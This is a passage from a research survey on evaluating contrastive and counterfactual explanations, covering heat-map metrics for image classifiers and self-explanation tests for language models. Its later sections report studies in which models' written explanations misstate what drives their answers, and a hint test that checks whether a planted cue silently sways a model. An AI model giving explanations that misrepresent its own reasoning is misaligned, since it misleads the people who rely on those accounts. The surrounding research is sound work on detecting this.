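Each rival counts in proportion to its probability. For the spoonbill, the flamingo has a weight of 0.62 and the fox 0.38, which gives 1.13 for the body and 1.62 each for the bill and the neck. Up to a constant factor, this is the gradient of P's softmax probability:

∂p(P) = p(P) (1 − p(P)) [∂y(P) − Σ α(s) ∂y(s)].

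For gradient-based methods, one can therefore get the contrastive map simply by starting backpropagation from the probability instead of the logit.

In *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025) repeated the experiments with their own code. They trained a 16-layer network on photographs of 200 bird species and used only pictures whose second most probable class had a probability above 0.1. They kept the regions that a map marked as positive, blurred the rest and measured the relative probability again. They altered the same number of pixels for both kinds of map, so neither kind could score better by marking a larger area.

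With Grad-CAM, keeping the regions from the ordinary map raised the top class's average from 0.712 to 0.747, while keeping those from the contrastive map raised it to 0.858. The difference between the maps was larger for the second class, which rose from 0.288 to 0.461 with the ordinary map and to 0.759 with the contrastive one. Using black or the average colour instead of blur changed these figures by less than 0.03.

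The advantage disappeared when the second class was improbable. On pictures where its probability was below 0.1, the top class's probability started at 0.985 and ended at 0.981 with the ordinary map and 0.979 with the contrastive one. Eriksson and colleagues explain that the remaining classes are then all about equally unlikely, so their maps tend to cancel out in the weighted average and leave the ordinary map. The top class's probability could also barely rise from 0.985. When they kept only the negative regions, the contrastive map still did better, lowering that probability to 0.351, compared with 0.442 for the ordinary map.

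Eriksson and colleagues also question how much the main result proves. A map computed from the softmax probability is almost bound to beat one computed from the logit if the evaluator then measures the probability. This is circular in the same way as scoring a counterfactual method on the distance it minimised. In another experiment, they used nine networks and nudged the pixels of ImageNet photographs slightly in the direction each map indicated. The ordinary gradient map raised the logit, while the contrastive map raised the probability and the accuracy. Each map did well on the output it was computed from, so the ranking depended largely on which output was measured.

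Relative probability is still a sensible measure for contrastive questions, because it changes only when one class becomes more likely relative to the other. An evaluation that uses it needs either explanation maps that were not derived from the same probability or a test whose answer is known in advance.

### Multiplying the probabilities

Two metrics from 2023, CAUC and CDROP, use the product from the last row of the table. Xie, Li and colleagues, in *Two-Stage Holistic and Contrastive Explanation of Image Classification*, illustrate them with a photograph that a network labels "cello" with a probability of 0.839. "Acoustic guitar" comes second at 0.081 and "violin" fourth at 0.021. They delete the pixels a map marks as salient, most important first, and track

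p(cello) × (1 − p(violin)).

CAUC is the area under this curve, and lower is better. CDROP measures how far the product drops, and higher is better. The paper's own contrastive map, which contrasts the cello with the violin, scored 0.023 on CAUC and 0.505 on CDROP. The ordinary Grad-CAM map scored 0.033 and 0.309. The contrastive map also marked fewer pixels, 2,377 compared with 12,402.

A weakness of the product is that, when the foil is improbable, CAUC can be almost the same test as ordinary deletion. With the violin at 0.021, the product starts at 0.839 × 0.979, or about 0.82, which is nearly the cello's own probability. It then falls whenever the cello's probability falls, even if all the lost probability goes to the guitar. The violin makes a noticeable difference only if its probability becomes substantial during the deletion.

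In *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026) also object to the multiplication and to the threshold that decides which pixels count as salient. The threshold relies on much of the map being zero, but maps for transformers, networks that process an image as a sequence of patches, are often dense, so the deletion may cover only a small part of what they mark. The researchers say CDROP adds a correction for how sparse the map is but keeps CAUC's other problems.

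### A score without a foil

The class deviation score (CDS), from *Counterfactual-Based Saliency mAP*, judges a changed picture x′ against the original x. It divides the fall in the predicted class's output by a penalty for disturbing the other classes:

CDS = (y(P) at x − y(P) at x′) / (1 + D).

D measures how much the change alters the other classes' outputs, using the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between their distributions before and after. A higher CDS is better. On ImageNet pictures with a 50-layer network, the paper's own method scored 5.96, the best rival 4.43 and a standard adversarial attack 0.67. The paper explains that its method leads because it searches for a change that affects the target class while holding the others steady, which is very close to what CDS rewards.

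The CDS formula doesn't include the foil. Suppose D is computed from a two-class softmax over the flamingo's and the fox's logits. Removing the bird's body then scores 1.52, and removing the bill and neck scores 1.47, although the classifier still answers "spoonbill" without the body and switches to "flamingo" without the bill and neck. CDS penalises the rise in the flamingo's logit as a side effect, but the paper's search for "Why P, rather than Q?" deliberately raises Q's logit, so CDS is a poor test of that search.

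The paper's other numerical tests do little to fill this gap. Its insertion and deletion scores are for maps that answer "Why P?". In a user study, 100 students gave the new maps an average rating of 4.34 out of 5, compared with 4.02 for Grad-CAM, but they were rating how confident the maps made them.

### Classes and groups of classes

Elisha and colleagues classify questions about a heat map by whether they have a foil and by how broad their classes are ("Why a husky?" or "Why a dog?"). They argue that existing metrics mostly test questions about a single class with no foil, and propose four new ones. Each new metric blacks out the top 10%, 20% and so on up to 90% of a map's pixels, then takes the area under a curve of softmax probabilities. They report the same trends with blur, noise and other fillings in place of black.

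The metric for two classes is the contrastive contrastivity score (CCS). With A for the predicted class and B for the foil,

CCS = area under [p(A) − p(B)].

For CCS, a high score is good, unlike for the deletion curves above, because the map shows the evidence for the foil. It answers "Why B, rather than A?", so removing that evidence should leave A well ahead. In the spoonbill picture, the bill and the neck count against the flamingo and the body is neutral, so the map for "flamingo rather than spoonbill" ranks the body first. On the logit gap, that order correctly gives the larger area, 1.67 instead of 0.33. Anyone who applied the formula to a map for "spoonbill rather than flamingo" and looked for high scores would rank the worst methods first.

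CCS poorly distinguishes evidence for the foil from irrelevant parts of the picture. When the network is confident in A, p(A) − p(B) is already near its maximum of 1, so removing evidence for B can hardly raise it. A map that marked empty sky first would also keep the difference high. A good score may therefore only mean that the map avoided the evidence for A. A random map would help show how large this effect is, but the published tables don't include one.

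The other three metrics cover groups of classes. Elisha and colleagues built these groups, each with at least five classes, from WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words in a hierarchy.

- CGC is for "Why a sports car and not another car?". It averages the fall in the sports car's probability and the mean rise among the other cars.
- PGS is for "Why a car?" and takes the mean fall across all cars.
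- CGS is for "Why a car and not a truck?" and averages the mean fall across cars and the mean rise across trucks.

The methods scored higher on PGS and CGS than on CCS and CGC, and Elisha and colleagues infer that broad categories are easier to explain. However, the scores can't be compared reliably because the formulas have different ranges. A group's probabilities sum to at most 1, so the mean fall in a group of five or more classes can't exceed 0.2. The reported PGS scores are as high as 46, and the CGC scores are about 5. If these are percentages, the PGS scores can't come from the formula as printed.

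### What happened when five methods met five metrics

The table gives results for ResNet-50, a 50-layer network, on ImageNet. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. Iterated Integrated Attributions (IIA) extends this to several layers of the network. Score-CAM weights each feature map by how the class's score changes when the map is used as a mask on the image. CAUC is in thousandths and CDROP is in hundredths.

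| Method | Deletion (low is good) | CAUC (low) | CDROP (high) | CDS (high) | CCS (high) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IIA | 11.41 | 3.16 | 7.85 | 6.24 | 25.07 |
| Score-CAM | 14.59 | 3.22 | 8.40 | 6.11 | 22.10 |
| Grad-CAM | 14.73 | 3.29 | 8.15 | 6.02 | 22.64 |
| Integrated Gradients | 18.45 | 3.35 | 7.54 | 5.95 | 13.48 |
| SHAP | 20.29 | 3.46 | 5.63 | 5.59 | 15.91 |

CAUC and CDS rank the five methods in the same order as ordinary deletion. For CAUC, this would be expected if the foil's probability rarely matters to the product. CCS ranks SHAP above Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM above Score-CAM, reversing the order of both pairs on deletion.

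These reversals are evidence that the method that scores better on "Why P?" isn't always better at "Why P, rather than Q?". The evidence isn't clean, though, because the maps changed along with the metric. For CCS, Elisha and colleagues used contrastive versions of the methods, which typically explain the difference between two classes' scores instead of one class's score. SHAP may have gained because it adapts better to this change than Integrated Gradients does. Scoring the same maps on both metrics would test whether changing the metric alone reverses the rankings.

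IIA ranks first on CCS but third on CDROP. Elisha and colleagues think the third place is inconsistent with IIA's focused, contrastive-looking maps, and conclude that CDROP probably fails to capture how well such maps discriminate between classes. Three of the four researchers also helped develop IIA. Their criticisms of CDROP may be right, but a map's appearance is a weak standard for judging a metric. Researchers built these metrics because convincing maps can be wrong. The third place could equally reflect a real fault in IIA. Settling this would require running both metrics on a network whose distinguishing features are known, such as one that can tell two classes apart only by a mark added to the pictures.

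### Does the map change when the class changes?

A simpler test checks only whether a method gives different maps for different classes. Xie and colleagues show why this test is needed with an image to which a network assigns a probability of 0.49 for screwdriver and 0.38 for syringe. The Grad-CAM maps for the two labels are almost identical, while the contrastive maps mark the handle for the screwdriver and the shaft for the syringe.

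*CASE* (Williamson, Ji and Dwyer, 2025) turned this into a statistical test. For each picture, the evaluator makes one map for the most probable class and another for the second most probable, then computes what percentage of their top 5% of pixels the two maps share. A method passes if the median overlap is significantly below 50%. For the bird classifier, we can compare the most important part instead of the top 5% of pixels. Grad-CAM ranks the body first for both the spoonbill and the flamingo, so the overlap is 100% and it fails.

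CASE is also the name of the paper's contrastive method. It takes the gradient for the target class and subtracts the component along the average gradient of the classes the network most often confuses with it. If the flamingo is the only such class, the spoonbill's gradient of 3, 1 and 1 for body, bill and neck becomes 1.09, 1.64 and 1.64. The flamingo's becomes 1.09, −1.64 and −1.64. The bill and neck now have the highest values in the spoonbill's map, while the body has the highest in the flamingo's, so the top features of the two maps do not overlap.

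The table shows which methods passed on ImageNet pictures that the networks had classified correctly.

| Method | ConvNeXt | DenseNet | ResNet | VGG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CASE | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Score-CAM | pass | pass | pass | fail |
| Grad-CAM++ | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| LayerCAM | pass | pass | fail | fail |
| Grad-CAM | fail | pass | fail | fail |
| Ablation-CAM | fail | pass | fail | fail |

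Every method passed on DenseNet, but that result depends on which layer supplies the map. In the layer Williamson and colleagues used, fewer than 20 channels respond to a typical class, compared with several hundred in the other networks. When they switched to a later layer in which nearly all channels respond, only CASE and Score-CAM passed. Because the result depends on the layer as well as the method, "Grad-CAM is insensitive to class" is too broad a conclusion.

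The test is also so easy that a random map would pass, because two random selections of 5% of the pixels overlap by only about 5% on average. On ResNet, Score-CAM passed even though Williamson and colleagues found that its maps for the two classes often looked identical or were missing altogether. Like the randomisation tests for ordinary heat maps, this test can expose a bad method but not show that a method is good. A faithful method may also fail. If a network tells two birds apart by the shape of the bill, the method may mark the bill for both.

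Williamson and colleagues therefore also tested the maps on the network, by removing the top 5% of pixels and measuring the drop in the predicted class's probability. CASE did about as well as the other methods on most networks, but on VGG its average drop was 0.132, significantly less than LayerCAM's 0.154 and Score-CAM's 0.147. They explain that the regions that distinguish two classes need not be the ones that most affect the network's confidence. For example, removing the bird's body lowers the spoonbill's logit most but leaves its lead over the flamingo's unchanged. A contrastive map can thus score worse on this test because it correctly highlights what distinguishes the two classes. Measuring the gap between the top two classes would have been a fairer test of CASE.

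### Parts that distinguish two species

An evaluator can also compare contrastive maps with an answer key, such as the one Wang and Vasconcelos built from the body parts that differ most between two bird species. For instance, the Laysan Albatross has a white throat and a yellow bill, while both are black in the Sooty Albatross.

Their method multiplies three maps: one showing the evidence for species A, one that is high where evidence for species B is low, and one showing the regions that make the network confident. The resulting maps located distinguishing parts better than ordinary maps for A. The improvement was larger when B resembled A, because the ordinary maps for two similar birds cover much the same area.

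Precision, the share of marked parts that are in the answer key, should be compared with chance. The key contains 80% of all combinations of part and species pair, so a method that picked annotated parts at random would be right about 80% of the time with a randomly chosen foil. The scores of 0.84 for Wang and Vasconcelos and 0.76 for Goyal and colleagues are therefore not far from chance. Chance precision is presumably lower for similar species, because fewer of their parts differ enough to be in the key. The lower scores with the harder foil may therefore reflect better performance than they appear to, but how much better is unknown without the chance level for those pairs.

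Recall, the share of the distinguishing parts that a map covers, was only 0.05 on VGG for a random foil. This is mostly because the researchers limited each marked region to about 0.5% of the picture to match the slower method, and a region that small can't cover many parts.

They also measured whether the regions marked in a picture of each species contain the same parts, by dividing the number of parts the two regions share by the number found in either. The score was 0.15 on VGG for small regions and a random foil, and rose to about 0.5 when the regions covered 10% of the picture. This suggests that the maps often mark the same parts in both pictures when the regions are larger. The measure requires a second picture, so it doesn't apply to a single heat map such as Contrast-CAM's.

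This kind of answer key requires annotated parts. For photographs of scenes, Wang and Vasconcelos used objects that appear in one type of scene and never in the other. Their 2023 paper, *A Generalized Explanation Framework for Visualization of Deep Learning Model Predictions*, extends the approach and treats ordinary attributions and "why not" explanations together.

### Concepts instead of pixels

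*Contrastive Concept Importance* (Visser, Roberts and Hammer, July 2026) makes the most direct use of the logit gap so far. It scores recurring visual patterns, called concepts, instead of pixels. For each class, it breaks the activity in a late layer of a 50-layer network into ten concepts, then uses Integrated Gradients to divide the logit gap between the target class and the foil among these concepts. A concept with a positive score favours the target, and one with a negative score favours the foil.

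To test the ranking, they remove concepts in order and record the gap. Their summary measure, "deletion lift", is the change in the gap in the predicted direction minus the change that another ranking produces. Across 202 pairs of ImageNet classes, removing the top two concepts gave a positive lift over a random ranking and, especially for concepts that favour the foil, over the usual ranking by importance to the target class.

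The contrastive ranking is almost guaranteed to beat a random one. In a network of this type, usually little more than an average and a linear layer lies between the late activity and the logits. When everything after the concepts is linear, a concept's score equals the amount by which removing it from the sum shrinks the gap. In the bird classifier, the bill contributes 2 to the gap, and removing it lowers the gap by exactly 2. Visser and colleagues also removed concepts from the original activity instead of their approximate reconstruction of it. This test is somewhat harder, but the direction of the effect still follows largely from the arithmetic. The comparison with ordinary importance is more informative, because it confirms that concepts important to a class often don't separate it from a particular rival.

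Their method also splits each score into an effect on the target's logit and an effect on the foil's. For the spoonbill and the flamingo, the body would contribute +3 and −3, which cancel, while the bill would contribute +1 and +1. AlRegib and Prabhushankar raised the problem that removal might lower P, raise Q or do both, and the split helps by showing which of these happened. When Visser and colleagues compared beagles with English foxhounds, which the network often confuses, several important concepts raised both logits, so their effects partly cancelled. With the Rhodesian ridgeback, which the network less often mistakes for a beagle, more concepts clearly favoured the beagle.

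### The choice of foil

When a metric compares the prediction with a foil, the score depends on which foil the evaluator picks, and researchers have no common rule for picking one. Xie and colleagues list five choices in earlier work: all the other classes together, any other class, the second most probable class, a class the user chooses, and the prediction of a smaller network.

These rules can lead to different questions about the same picture. In the photograph of the cello, the second most probable class is acoustic guitar, but the guitar is a separate object on the left, so "Why cello, rather than guitar?" mostly tests whether the map highlights the right object. Violin is only the fourth most probable class, but it competes with cello as a label for the same object. "Why cello, rather than violin?" therefore tests whether the map highlights the detail that matters, which Xie and colleagues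 identify as the bottom of the instrument's body.

They separate the two cases by grouping classes that often appear together among a network's top guesses. A map first contrasts the groups and then the classes within each group. The groups reflect which classes the network confuses, and these don't always have similar meanings. Screwdrivers and syringes, for example, are far apart in WordNet but close together in this grouping. Elisha and colleagues choose as the foil the most probable other class from the same WordNet group, so their rule could easily miss the syringe even when it is the network's only serious alternative to the screwdriver.

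When the foil is easy, a contrastive test resembles an ordinary one. Prabhushankar and colleagues found that most of the 999 possible foils for the bullmastiff produced nearly the same map, so a benchmark that draws foils at random would mainly score that map. Difficult foils lower the scores. On ResNet-50, replacing a random species with a similar one reduced precision against the bird answer key from 0.81 to 0.60 for Wang and Vasconcelos's method, and from 0.77 to 0.57 for Goyal and colleagues' method. Changing the foil therefore lowered precision by about 0.2, several times the difference between the methods, so precision figures from studies with different foils aren't comparable.

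Visser and colleagues varied the foil systematically for 12 target classes, moving it further away in WordNet step by step. At each step they removed the two highest-ranked concepts and compared the change in two gaps, one between the target and the foil and one between a broad group, such as dogs, and everything outside it:

specificity = change in the class gap / (change in the class gap + change in the group gap).

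A value of 0.5 means that both changed equally. Specificity tended to rise as the foil became more distant, which Visser and colleagues take as a sign that the method follows the semantic structure of the classes. The explanation was least specific for close pairs such as beagles and foxhounds, where the concepts that best separated the two breeds also carried much of the evidence that the animal was a dog. Part of the rise comes from the measure itself, because removing evidence for "dog" barely affects a beagle's lead over a foxhound but greatly reduces its lead over a truck.

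The number of foils seems to matter less than which classes are chosen. Williamson and colleagues built CASE maps by contrasting the target with 1, 3, 5 or 10 of the classes most often confused with it, and neither the overlap nor the drop in confidence changed much.

When a network makes a mistake, the obvious foil is the correct label, however low a probability the network gives it. Eriksson and colleagues suggest using contrastive maps to explain such mistakes, but a map that weights rivals by their probability gives an improbable correct label very little weight. To find out why the network answered "flamingo" rather than the correct "spoonbill", a developer needs a method that lets them choose "spoonbill" as the foil and a metric that uses the network's score for "spoonbill".

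## Counterfactual and contrastive explanations of language models

A language model writes text one token at a time, computing a logit for every token in its vocabulary at each step. The bird classifier chooses among three answers, but a language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens. Every token it didn't choose is a possible foil, and if the foil is a whole answer instead of a word, the number of possible foils has no limit. Words also can't be changed gradually, as a pixel's brightness can. No word lies halfway between "dog" and "cat", so a search that moves the input in small steps can end at numbers that don't correspond to any text. Language models can also write explanations of their own answers. These often read well because the models learned from explanations that people wrote, but fluency is not evidence that they describe how the model reached its answer.

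### Why this word rather than another

*Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability* (2021) explained why text classifiers chose one label rather than another, such as why a biography was labelled as a dentist's rather than a surgeon's. Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, extended the approach to next-word prediction. Given "Can you stop the dog from", the language model GPT-2 continues with "barking". Ordinary attributions usually put the most weight on the word just before the prediction. Here that word is "from", which explains why the next word ends in "-ing" but not why it is "barking" rather than "crying" or "walking". The important word is "dog" for the contrast with "crying" and "stop" for the contrast with "walking".

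Their contrastive scores explain the gap between two outputs instead of a single output. The simplest method erases one input word at a time. With q(t) for the model's output for the target word and q(f) for the foil, word i gets the score

[q(t) − q(t without i)] − [q(f) − q(f without i)].

In the explanation for spoonbill rather than flamingo, the body again cancels out. The other two methods use the gradient of q(t) − q(f) with respect to a word's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the word inside the model. One takes the size of this gradient, and the other multiplies the gradient by the embedding.

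To score the explanations, Yin and Neubig used sentences in which one known word determines the correct choice. They took these from BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs that differ in one word, with only one grammatical sentence in each pair. In "Many teenagers were helping themselves", the word "teenagers" rules out "herself", so a good explanation should rank "teenagers" first. They wrote rules to find the decisive word in 12 types of sentence. One of their measures, the mean reciprocal rank, gives a sentence 1 point if the explanation ranks the decisive word first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third, and so on, then averages the points across sentences. The table shows some of the results for GPT-2.

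| What decides the choice | Random ranking | Gradient × embedding: ordinary | contrastive | Erasure: ordinary | contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "teenagers … themselves" | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| "those lucky guys" | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| "this mouse" | 0.44 | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.35 |

Contrastive scores did better overall, but not in the last row, where the decisive word comes directly before the noun. There, an ordinary attribution that always marks the preceding word will be correct regardless of what the model did. The advantage of contrastive scores usually grew with the distance between the decisive word and the prediction. The results also depend on the model. With GPT-Neo, another language model, contrastive erasure beat ordinary erasure even on sentences like the one in the last row (0.76 against 0.55).

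This answer key has the same weakness as the one for bird parts, because it records what grammar requires and the model may rely on something else. One of the rules is also doubtful. In "Even these trucks have often slowed", it marks "even" as the evidence for choosing "often" over "ever". But "ever" is wrong because the sentence has no word like "not", and a ranking of the words present can't identify a missing one.

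Yin and Neubig also tested whether the explanations help people predict the model. Ten graduate students in machine learning saw a text, two possible next words and an explanation, and guessed which word GPT-2 had favoured. Across 4,000 guesses, their accuracy was 61.4% without an explanation, 64.0% and 63.1% with two ordinary methods, and 65.6% and 64.6% with the contrastive versions of those methods. The contrastive versions improved accuracy by about 1.5 percentage points, which is at the usual threshold of statistical significance (p = 0.050). In half of the examples, GPT-2 had chosen the wrong word. On these, students scored 48.3% without an explanation and 52.3% with a contrastive one, so even the better explanations hardly helped them spot the model's mistakes. However, the students called 64.9% of the contrastive erasure explanations useful, compared with 46.5% of the ordinary ones.

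### When contrast makes little difference

If people explain things contrastively, as Miller argued, their explanations should resemble contrastive attributions more than ordinary ones. *Rather a Nurse than a Physician* (Eberle, Chalkidis et al., 2023) tested this with 100 short biographies of people in five medical occupations. Annotators marked the words that showed why someone was, for example, a surgeon, or why that person was a surgeon rather than a physician. They marked an average of four words with a foil and eight without one. In one surgeon's biography, they marked "medical degree" only without a foil, which makes sense because physicians have medical degrees too.

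Apart from this, the choice of words changed little. Cohen's kappa between the two sets of annotations (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect agreement) ranged from 0.4 to 0.73 across occupations. Annotators who had answered the same question agreed with each other about as much. The models' contrastive and ordinary attributions also matched the human annotations about equally well, differing by at most 0.06 across all occupations. Eberle and colleagues conclude that people don't necessarily explain contrastively by default.

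The two kinds of attribution were often nearly the same. For RoBERTa, a model with a standard classification layer, their rank correlation was between 0.88 and 0.93, and it exceeded 0.99 when there were only two possible labels. For T5, which writes the label as text and so chooses from a whole vocabulary, the correlation was only 0.38 to 0.62. This helps reconcile the study with Yin and Neubig's results, because a foil adds little when there are few labels with distinctive vocabularies, and more when many words could plausibly come next.

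Agreement with human annotations is also weak evidence of faithfulness. The annotations contained no gendered words, but the models' five highest-scoring words sometimes included them, especially for nurses and surgeons, two occupations with a strong gender imbalance in the data. An attribution that correctly showed such a bias would score lower because it differed from the annotations.

### Predicting the answers to changed questions

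Yin and Neubig's students had to guess the same prediction that the explanation was about, so the explanation could have given the answer away. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) avoids this by asking for predictions on different inputs. Suppose a model answers "yes" to "Can eagles fly?" and explains that all birds can fly. A reader would expect it to answer "yes" to "Can penguins fly?" If it answers "no", the explanation has misled the reader about the model. Chen and colleagues call the property they measure counterfactual simulatability.

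The evaluator first asks the model a question and collects its answer and explanation. Another language model then writes related questions that the explanation might settle, ten per explanation in one of the two experiments and six in the other. A reader predicts the model's answer to each new question, but only if the explanation logically implies one, and the evaluator discards the rest. The reader may fill gaps with common knowledge. From "omnivores can use chopsticks", for instance, the reader should infer "yes" for pigs. Finally, the evaluator puts the remaining questions to the model and computes two scores:

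precision = correct predictions / all predictions

generality = 1 − average similarity between pairs of the remaining questions.

Precision measures how often the predictions a reader draws from an explanation match the model's outputs, and generality measures how varied the inputs covered by those predictions are. For the bird classifier, the explanation "any picture with this body is a spoonbill" implies the label "spoonbill" for three altered pictures: one without the bill, one without the neck and one without either. The classifier labels the first two "spoonbill" and the third "flamingo", so precision is 2/3. Generality is one minus the average similarity between pairs of pictures, where similarity is the number of remaining parts the two pictures share divided by the number found in either. The average similarity is 0.44, so generality is 0.56.

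Chen and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on yes-or-no questions that require several facts, and on choosing the better of two replies to a post. On the first task, precision was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and 81–84% for GPT-4. In one case, GPT-4 wrote that a bacon sandwich was hard to get in Casablanca because people in Morocco don't commonly eat pork, but then answered "no" when asked whether pork belly was hard to find there. Explanations written before the answer were no more precise than those written afterwards. Precision was also almost uncorrelated (about 0.02) with how plausible people found an explanation.

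As a check, they forced the model to justify the answer it had not chosen. Precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%, so the measure can detect a bad explanation. They didn't measure how well readers would have predicted the model without any explanation. The models answered 75.9% of the original yes-or-no questions correctly, so a reader who simply gave the right answer each time might have come close to the reported precision. On the task with two replies, precision was higher, up to 93%, but the "reader" was GPT-4. When GPT-4 predicts its own answers, it may succeed just by giving the answer it would have given anyway.

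### Measuring what the explanation adds

Later studies include the missing baseline, which is how accurate predictions are without an explanation. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) has people and language models predict before and after seeing an explanation, to test whether they improve. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), explanations from every model tested raised prediction accuracy, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. These gains are better evidence than high precision alone, but even the best models' explanations corrected only about a third of the wrong predictions.

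The form of the explanation also matters. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) turned feature attributions into sentences and compared them with explanations the models wrote themselves. Among the attributions, those that quoted whole sentences of evidence helped prediction most. Using a language model to make the attributions more fluent didn't necessarily help, and a plain template worked considerably better. According to *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026), this line of work found that the models' own step-by-step reasoning helps prediction much more than attributions do.

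Most of these studies replace human readers with language models to save money. According to the subtitle of *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, these simulators can make their predictions without using the explanation. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) tries to prevent one form of this by telling the simulator that the model it is predicting makes mistakes, so always predicting the correct answer won't work. This instruction doesn't guarantee that the simulator uses the explanation, so evaluators still need a no-explanation baseline to measure how much the explanation contributed.

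In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) moved the test from exam-style questions to odd behaviour in real conversations. When the model Gemma 3 explained a short program, it misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. After an investigating agent renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30. The agent tries 5 to 15 such edits for each behaviour. A claim that an edit matters counts as true if the edit changes the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if the change is at most 15 points.

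Karvonen and colleagues then gave another model the conversation and one of these claims, and asked how likely the claim was to be true. Access to any of three tools that interpret the original model's internal activity didn't improve the second model's predictions. The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the feature that the edit changed and the behaviour, but almost never the connection between them. One tool's outputs explicitly stated a causal link between them for only 0.6% of the true claims. In the terms of the 2022 survey, the tools described what was correlated with the behaviour, but judging the claims required knowing what would change it.

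### Asking a model to flip its own answer

A doctor whose diagnostic model predicts a high risk of heart disease might ask what would have to be different for the prediction to be "low risk". The model can generate a changed patient record, and an evaluator can test this explanation by submitting the new record to the model and checking whether the prediction becomes "low risk". *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) introduced this kind of check for several types of self-explanation and found that the results depended heavily on the model and the dataset.

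*Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar, 2025) tested whether seven open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters could explain their answers with counterfactuals. Each model answered a question, rewrote the question so that its own answer would change to a given target, and then answered the rewritten version. On film reviews, six of the seven models reached the target in 84% to 99% of cases. On school mathematics problems, no model exceeded 13%. In one problem, a model correctly calculated that a box of sweets weighed 16 pounds, and then had to change the problem so that its answer would be 25. It changed one quantity, which made the correct answer 22, and then answered 26.

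The mathematics results are hard to interpret as a test of self-knowledge, because a model has to design a problem with a given solution and then solve it, so it can fail through poor arithmetic alone. The successes on film reviews are also less impressive than they look, because the valid edits changed between 42% and 80% of the text on average. Rewriting most of a negative review as praise will change almost any classifier's prediction, and it doesn't show which words mattered.

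Validity scores also depend on whether the evaluator asks the second question in the same conversation or a new one. One Mistral model gave the target answer to 86% of its rewritten mathematics problems when the earlier exchange was still in its context, but to 0% in a new conversation. Only the new conversation is a fair test of validity, because the 86% mostly reflects the model having the target answer in its context.

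Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, also measured whether the edits were as small as possible. This requires knowing the smallest edit that would have worked, so they built three small datasets, on income, house prices and heart disease, that contained every combination of two to four features. Each had fewer than 2,000 rows. They put every row to the model, which gave them a complete map of its answers, and then compared each self-written edit with the nearest row that had the other answer:

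excess distance = distance to the model's edit − distance to the nearest row with the other answer.

The scale runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is the distance between the two most different rows. In the bird classifier, removing all three parts is a valid way to get "fox", but it takes one more removal than necessary.

When Mayne and colleagues asked models for a counterfactual without asking for the smallest change, the edits nearly always flipped the answer but were far larger than necessary. OpenAI's o3 flipped the answer every time, with an average excess distance of 0.16 for income, 0.42 for house prices and 0.50 for heart disease. Asked to make a house worth more than $1.5 million, it chose the largest house in the dataset 46% of the time. When the instructions asked for the smallest possible change, the models often made edits too small to flip the answer. On the income data, the average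 share of valid edits, meaning those that flipped the answer, fell from 97% to 36%. Across all models and datasets, 2.9% of edits matched a smallest valid edit without the instruction, and 14.9% did with it.

They ruled out two simple causes. The reasoning models could compare distances almost perfectly, and o3 made no mistakes in 1,000 trials. The boundary between the answers was also stable enough to find. When they reworded the prediction question 50 times for one model, 91.4% of its failed edits failed under every wording. They found a more likely cause in 30 samples of another model's written reasoning, where the model never tried to predict its own answer to the edited record. Explicitly instructing it to do so raised its validity only from 21.4% to 23.3%.

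These models are now old, and larger models did better in some families. Dehghanighobadi and colleagues found that the larger Llama model produced valid edits more often than the smaller one on all six datasets, but the results for Mistral and Gemma were mixed. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) finds that success depends mainly on scale. It also finds a version of the same trade-off. When the prompt guided models with a rationale, their edits became smaller and closer to the evidence people would choose, but flipped the answer less often.

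Karvonen and colleagues trained two models on the measured effects of prompt edits, and both became much better at predicting whether an edit would change their own behaviour. But a different model trained on the same data predicted that behaviour just as well. The improvement therefore seems to come from evidence that other models can also learn from, rather than from a model's special access to its own workings.

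### Which question each measure tests

A written explanation usually answers "Why P?", but most of the tests for it ask "What if?".

| Measure | What the evaluator compares | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Grammatical evidence | Highest-ranked words and the word that settles the grammar | Why P, rather than Q? |
| Human annotations | Words marked by the method and by people | Why P?, with or without a foil |
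| Removing words the model named as important | Answers before and after | Why P? |
| Simulation precision and gain | Predicted and actual answers to changed questions | What if? |
| Validity and excess distance of self-written edits | Intended and actual answers, and the size of the edit | What if? |
| Removing a planted hint | Answers with and without the hint | What if? |
| Edits to real prompts | Predicted and measured changes in behaviour | What if? |

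AlRegib and Prabhushankar described the reverse situation for heat maps, where all the tests on the network concerned "Why P?".

The hint test adds a misleading cue to the prompt, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is (B)", and checks whether the model's answer changes when the cue is removed. The test has a clear right answer but covers only one kind of influence. Karvonen and colleagues report that the training method in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* improved results by 35 percentage points with hints but only 2 points on more general benchmark questions.

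Researchers have also begun to evaluate the measures themselves. In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026) used two faithfulness metrics to select written explanations and found that the metrics can differ substantially in which explanations they rate most faithful. Sun's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), includes a framework for testing how reliable such metrics are for step-by-step reasoning. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that existing faithfulness tests don't suit self-explanations, partly because a model can give different answers and explanations each time it runs. That is a good objection to a test that runs the model once, but it has less force against Karvonen and colleagues' method, which compares how often a behaviour occurs over 30 responses.

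### Easier to ask again, harder to choose what to ask

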